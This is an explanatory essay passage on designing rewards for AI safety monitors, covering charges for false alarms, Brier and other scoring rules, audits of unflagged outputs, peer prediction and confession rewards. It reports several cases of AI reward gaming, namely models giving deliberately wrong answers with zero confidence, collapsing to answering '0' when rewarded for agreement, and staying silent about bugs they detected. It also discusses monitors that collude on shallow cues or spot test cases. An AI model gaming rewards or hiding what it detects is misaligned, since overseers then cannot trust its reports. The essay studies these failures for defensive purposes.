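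Some developers may also value a high number of flags because they could cite it as proof of diligence if accused of carelessness. A missed danger can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, while few outsiders notice the hours that reviewers waste.

A possible example is Amazon's search for images of child sexual abuse in material it had collected for training AI models. An automatic tool compared the files with a database of known images. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold". Amazon believed it had over-reported to avoid missing anything.

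In a letter to US senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon said that in 2025 it had reported 1,098,047 possible cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. Amazon's staff later confirmed 4,376 of them. Amazon retracted the other 99.6 percent as false alarms, about 250 for every real case.

The low threshold made sense for filtering Amazon's training data, because removing a million harmless items made little difference when it was scanning billions. Sending them all to NCMEC before anyone had checked them was much harder to justify, because NCMEC also has to find the reports that matter.

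A company that simply feared missing a case would have behaved as Amazon did, and Amazon did not say that it wanted a large number to show how careful it was. But it had an interest in accurate reports and still sent more than a million false ones, so a developer's good intentions are not enough to keep false alarms down. Amazon says it improved its detection in 2026 to reduce false reports substantially.

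## Reward schemes that favour accurate flags

Amazon's million false reports probably made more work for NCMEC than for Amazon. A developer can penalise an AI monitor for the work its false alarms create. The developer can also reward the monitor for stating honest probabilities or for agreeing with other monitors. Nearly all such schemes need somebody to find out, at least some of the time, which outputs were unsafe.

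### Charging for false alarms

A charge should reflect what each kind of error costs. Suppose that checking a flag takes $20 of a reviewer's time and that a missed unsafe output does $2,000 of damage on average (both figures are invented). A correct flag then saves $1,980, and a false alarm wastes $20. If the developer uses these amounts as the reward and the charge, the monitor's threshold is 20 / (1,980 + 20), or 1 percent. At that probability, the expected damage from ignoring an output equals the cost of checking it.

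Estimating the damage from a miss is the hard part. If a miss costs only $200, the threshold should be 10 percent, and a monitor set to 1 percent will raise far too many flags. The cost of a false alarm also varies, because an extra flag does little harm when reviewers are idle but a lot when it delays the discovery of a real danger.

Setting the penalty for false flags too high also discourages correct ones. With a reward of 1 for a correct flag and a penalty of 9 for a false one, flagging raises the monitor's expected score only if the output is more than 90 percent likely to be unsafe. Subtle misbehaviour may never look that certain, so the monitor would score best by never flagging it.

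In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) produced this kind of silence in a small model solving school mathematics problems. The model gained a point for a correct answer, got nothing for "I don't know" and lost points for a wrong answer. Before training, about 70 percent of its answers were right. The model kept answering when the penalty was about 3 points. With a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3 percent of the problems, though it could probably have solved many of the others.

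They also trained two small models to review computer programs, half of which contained a bug. A model received a fixed reward for calling a program correct, and nobody checked that verdict. It received a larger reward for calling the program buggy, but only if it supplied an input that made the program fail. A false alarm carried no explicit penalty, but the model lost the reward it would have received for approving the program.

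When the average reward for trying to prove a bug was slightly lower than for approving the buggy program, both models almost stopped reporting bugs. When it was three times as high, they reported 93 and 87 percent of the bugs, but the share of correct programs they approved fell from 80 and 74 percent to 45 and 52 percent. When it was twice as high, they approved about as many correct programs as before training. Each result comes from a single training run per model.

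The false alarms are surprising because no input can make a correct program fail, so they never earned a reward. Bottman and Oblomkov argue that each rewarded report made the model slightly more inclined to call any program buggy. The threshold formula assumes that a monitor weighs each case separately, which a model in training doesn't quite do. A developer should therefore treat the calculated charge as a starting point and measure both kinds of error during training.

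Training also has to include harmless examples. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model only on buggy programs, after 30 steps it no longer approved any correct programs.

The researchers made models less likely to stay silent by starting with generous rewards and reducing them later. They tested this on logic puzzles, where a flag was a claim that a conclusion did not follow from the given facts. A model that started with generous rewards learned to prove such claims more reliably. After the reduction, it still made them in at least 67 percent of the cases where such a claim was correct. When the same model was trained with the lower rewards from the start, its rate fell to between 4 and 15 percent and recovered to at most 47 percent.

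Models that stopped flagging in an easier version of the puzzles could still tell the cases apart. A simple classifier reading their internal activations separated the cases well. A monitor that raises no flags may therefore have detected the problems it doesn't report.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

A charge fixes one threshold in advance, whereas a proper scoring rule lets the developer ask for the monitor's probability estimate and choose the threshold afterwards. The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where unsafe counts as 1 and safe as 0. A lower score is better, so training uses it as a penalty.

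Suppose a monitor believes that an output is unsafe with probability 0.3:

| Reported probability | Penalty if unsafe | Penalty if safe | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

If the monitor believes *p* and reports *q*, its average penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The monitor's report affects only the squared term, which is zero when the report matches what the monitor believes. Exaggerating a suspicion lowers the monitor's expected reward as much as understating it by the same amount.

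Scoring rules are closely related to deductions for wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, start from a quiz that gives one point for a right answer and deducts enough for a wrong one that answering is worthwhile only above a chosen confidence. They prove that combining such quizzes over all possible thresholds gives a reward that is highest on average when one states one's true confidence. One way of weighting the thresholds gives a point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty.

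Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already tried that reward on a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model answered factual questions, some of them given without the paragraphs needed to answer them, and stated its confidence each time. A second copy received a reward only for correct answers, and its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of 37 percentage points. With the Brier penalty, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1 percent, compared with 63.0).

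On unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was still 21 points, compared with 46 for the copy. A monitor trained this way could therefore give misleading probabilities for a new kind of misbehaviour. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

The point for correctness is essential when a model scores its own answers. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model with the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero. The model had learned to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, which earns a perfect score. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty relative to the point for correctness also lowered accuracy. Giving up then earned a higher score on average than trying whenever the model had less than an even chance of being right, and its accuracy on the hardest questions in one set fell from 21 to 10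 percent.

A monitor judging another model's output can't use this trick, because its report doesn't change whether the output was unsafe. The Brier penalty should be enough by itself, as long as the verdict used for scoring doesn't depend on the monitor's report.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to monitoring in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, in which a model estimated the probability of news events it could not influence. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B under five proper scoring rules. With the Brier rule, its average Brier score on 965 new questions, where lower is better, fell from 0.186 before training to 0.165 after. Since 28.5 percent of the events happened, a forecast of 28.5 percent for every question would have scored 0.204.

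All five rules reward honesty in theory, but they did not work equally well. The logarithmic rule, which punishes confident mistakes severely, left an average gap of 4 points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, compared with 11 before training. A rule that concentrates on probabilities near 50 percent left a gap of almost 10. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

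For a safety monitor, the choice of scoring rule matters most at low probabilities. If an output has a 1 percent chance of being unsafe and the monitor reports 0.1 percent, the average Brier penalty rises by less than 0.0001. Training would therefore do little to correct the mistake, even though the mistake could keep the output below the threshold for review. A rule that penalises errors at low probabilities more heavily is probably better when unsafe outputs are rare.

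Accurate probabilities can also be useless. If 1 percent of outputs are unsafe, a monitor that reports 1 percent for every output is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies, but it doesn't help reviewers decide which outputs to check. Developers therefore need to measure both calibration and resolution, the extent to which a judge distinguishes dangerous cases from harmless ones. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which applies the Brier score to AI safety judges, separates the two.

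Any extra benefit from a high report undermines the scheme. Suppose the monitor also earns 0.1 whenever it reports at least 0.5, perhaps because such reports open an investigation. A monitor that believes the probability is 0.3 would then do best to report 0.5, since the exaggeration lowers its expected accuracy score by only 0.04. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses this kind of inflation formally.

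### Checking what the monitor did not flag

Penalties and scoring rules work only on cases where somebody establishes the truth. Flagged cases are the easiest to check because reviewers have to look at them anyway, but checking only those cases hides the misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, the monitor raised 585 flags, of which 90 were correct. Reviewers who checked only those flags would get the same result whether the monitor had missed 10 unsafe outputs or 1,000, so they could not apply any penalty the developer had set for misses.

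*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves a general version of this for searches meant to find nearly everything relevant. Checking the items a search selected guarantees nothing about the items it missed.

A researcher describes making this mistake in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of coding agents. On the first pass, the scoring software showed the researcher only messages that a text search had already marked, so the researcher didn't review any that the search had missed. Later passes caught some of the gaps, but in three sets of test runs, nobody read 53 of the 135 runs.

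The remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged outputs as well. This can take a lot of work when misses are rare. If 10 of the 9,415 outputs that the monitor did not flag are unsafe, a random sample of 300 has a 72 percent chance of containing none of them. Finding none in the sample would still be consistent with up to about 94 misses at the 95 percent confidence level.

Reviewers are more likely to find missed problems if they sample more heavily from outputs that the monitor scored just below its threshold. They still need to check some outputs with very low scores, because a monitor will also give low scores to the kinds of problems it can't detect.

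The results of one audit can show which records to check next. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an audit of 350 LinkedIn records labelled by an AI model found 62 misses and only 8 false positives. The next round of checks therefore concentrates on unflagged records. Combining the model with a location-based rule reduced the misses to 28 and raised the false positives to 12, so in that case the next round covers both flagged and unflagged records.

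In a known-case audit, the developer gives the monitor cases whose right answers it already knows, ideally mixed in with the monitor's ordinary work. The developer can include as many unsafe cases as it likes instead of waiting for rare real ones. With 500 unsafe cases, it could measure a miss rate of 10 percent to within about 3 percentage points. It can use harmless cases to measure the false alarm rate in the same way.

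Creating these cases takes care. For the sycophancy cases in AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues discarded any example that the model got wrong even without the misleading cue. For the specification gaming cases, two experts had to agree that the model had exploited a loophole.

Such rules make the answers trustworthy, but they also exclude cases on which experts disagree. A monitor may therefore make more mistakes in real use than in the audit. It might also recognise the test cases and check them more carefully. Developers need new cases regularly, and should keep some out of training so that the monitor can't learn the answers.

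### Rewarding monitors for agreeing

Peer prediction is designed for cases where nobody can establish the truth, even for a sample. It compares one reporter's answer with another's. In the simplest version, two monitors judge the same output separately and both earn a reward if they agree. If each expects the other to judge the output similarly and report that judgement honestly, honest reporting can be the best way to match.

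Reporters are also in equilibrium when they all give the same answer every time, meaning no reporter gains by changing its answer alone. For example, two monitors that always answer "safe" will agree every time without reading anything.

Rewarding monitors simply for agreeing works especially badly when unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose two monitors match the one in the earlier example, with a miss rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and 1 percent of outputs are unsafe. If their errors are unrelated and one monitor finds an output suspicious, the chance that the other does too is only about 18 percent. The first monitor is therefore more likely to be rewarded if it says "safe", even if it expects the other to report honestly.

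Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, study a correction that Dasgupta and Ghosh had devised. It rewards two reporters for agreeing about the same case and deducts a point if their answers about two different cases also match. With the two monitors above, the averages would be:

| | Both honest | Both always say "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the same output | 90.4% | 100% |
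| Agreement on different outputs | 89.0% | 100% |
| Difference, which sets the reward | 1.4 points | 0 |

Honest reporting now earns a higher reward than saying "safe" every time. Shnayder and colleagues extend the scheme to questions with more than two possible answers. Under their assumptions, no combination of strategies earns more on average than honest reporting, and answering without looking at the case earns strictly less.

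The guarantee holds only if the reporters have nothing else to coordinate on. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that students grading each other's essays could all base their marks on length, which takes no effort to see. AI monitors could do the same by flagging every output that contains the word "password". If a tenth of outputs contain it, two monitors always agree when they judge the same output, and agree 82 percent of the time when they judge different ones. The difference is 18 points, compared with 1.4 points for honest reporting. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on the reports, and designed without knowing how the reporters' information is distributed, can rule this out in every setting.

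They recommend comparing some reports with those of a trusted evaluator and paying a flat amount for the rest. The extra reward for careful work on a checked report, multiplied by the chance of a check, must at least equal the cost of working carefully. If careful work costs $1 in effort and the extra reward is $10, checking one report in ten is enough. None of the peer-prediction schemes they examined, when added to the checks, reduced the number of checks needed to make honesty the most attractive outcome for everyone.

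The case for using trusted checks is even stronger for AI monitors, because copies of one model share errors and can agree without coordinating. The developer also doesn't need to give unchecked reports a flat reward, since it can train only on the checked ones.

Language models trained to agree have ended up giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model rewarded for matching the majority of its own attempts at a science problem. The model learned to answer "0" to every problem and earned the full reward. In the two examples shown, its reasoning had reached the right answer before it wrote "0". *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that came to favour the same letter on every multiple-choice question and got 12 percent right.

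Agreement can still be a useful reward for a short time. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that, at the start of training, a majority-vote reward pushes a small model in almost the same direction as the true answers would (a similarity of 0.997, where 1 means identical). The model's attempts are still varied enough then for the majority to be informative.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a more elaborate form of peer prediction. A separate model, the "expert", predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's. The second participant earns a reward if its answer improves the prediction. An honest and informative answer should help most, because it gives the expert information about the question that the first participant probably also has.

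Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. Rewards from an expert model about one sixtieth its size restored most of the lost truthfulness. An ordinary AI judge of the same size as the expert did worse. This makes peer prediction more promising for cases where the monitor is much more capable than anyone available to check it.

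The proof that honesty earns the highest reward assumes that participants have the same expectations about one another's answers, or that the pool of models is large and diverse. It also treats each participant as having a single private answer, so an easily spotted shared cue like the word "password" could still cause trouble. The method has been used to train a model to answer questions truthfully, but nobody yet knows whether it works for safety flags.

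### Keeping the judge independent

Whoever judges which flags were correct determines what the monitor learns, so the judge should have no stake in the answer. Under Order 00447, the officers who made the arrests also recommended the sentences, and they knew the limit on how many people their region could sentence. A developer can separate these roles, give the monitor no extra reward when a flag leads to a penalty for another model, and avoid telling the judge how many flags to expect.

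In Turtel and colleagues' forecasting experiment, the model made its forecast using only news published before a cutoff date. A separate system, which did not see the forecast, then used later news to decide whether the event had happened. This separation prevented a confident forecast from influencing the verdict, but Turtel and colleagues did not run a version without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

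A reviewer of AI flags can work in much the same way. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a check of 90 of the 1,400 tasks in a cybersecurity test on which two rounds of AI review had agreed. Two people examined each task independently, without seeing the AI reports or the existing labels. They overturned two labels, both false alarms. In the 40 sampled tasks where the AI reviewers had found no problem, the people found none either. With so few tasks checked, however, as many as 7 percent of such tasks could still contain a problem.

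Including unflagged cases also stops reviewers from guessing the answer just because a case was sent to them. A reviewer who sees only flags will soon learn whether most are true or false, and may stop reading carefully. If about half the cases are unflagged, the reviewer has to look at each one.

Explanations like CriticGPT's can help a reviewer notice a subtle fault, and hiding the monitor's explanation removes that help. One compromise is to ask the reviewer for a verdict, then show the explanation and record whether the verdict changes. If reviewers often change their verdicts and later evidence shows they were wrong to, the explanations are persuasive but misleading.

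A developer may also need to keep the monitor from knowing what a label will lead to, since a label's stated consequences swayed Claude Opus 4.8. The developer can leave those consequences out of the prompt, though a capable monitor might guess them.

### Rewarding confessions

A developer can also reward a model for reporting its own faults. OpenAI did this in 2025, in work that *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises. The model gave its main answer, then wrote a separate confession. The reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model had done the task, and the trained models seldom failed to report their misbehaviour.

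The two rewards are kept separate because a model that loses points by confessing has an incentive not to confess. A developer who later used confessions to penalise the model would restore that incentive, as the Inquisition did by breaking the promise in its Edict of Grace. But separate rewards also let the model keep whatever it gained by cheating, so the scheme can reveal misconduct without discouraging it.

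Leaving confessions unrewarded is risky too. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for solving them. The 20 versions solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. Tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers could change how often a model admitted failure.

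The differences shrank when Feng and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on puzzles it failed, but the model then solved fewer puzzles. They also taught a model to use a polite phrase only when the prompt contained a particular marker, and 19 of 20 versions still followed this rule perfectly at the end of training. Honest reporting would probably be more consistent if training clearly specified when a model should admit a fault.

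Models can also learn to confess from examples. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit simple factual mistakes when asked. In a separate test, the same models admitted to pursuing goals they had been told to conceal. Questioning them detected these goals with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

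Rewarding every confession, true or not, would have the same flaw as rewarding every flag. To find out whether a model confesses falsely, the developer needs to question it about tasks they know it did honestly.
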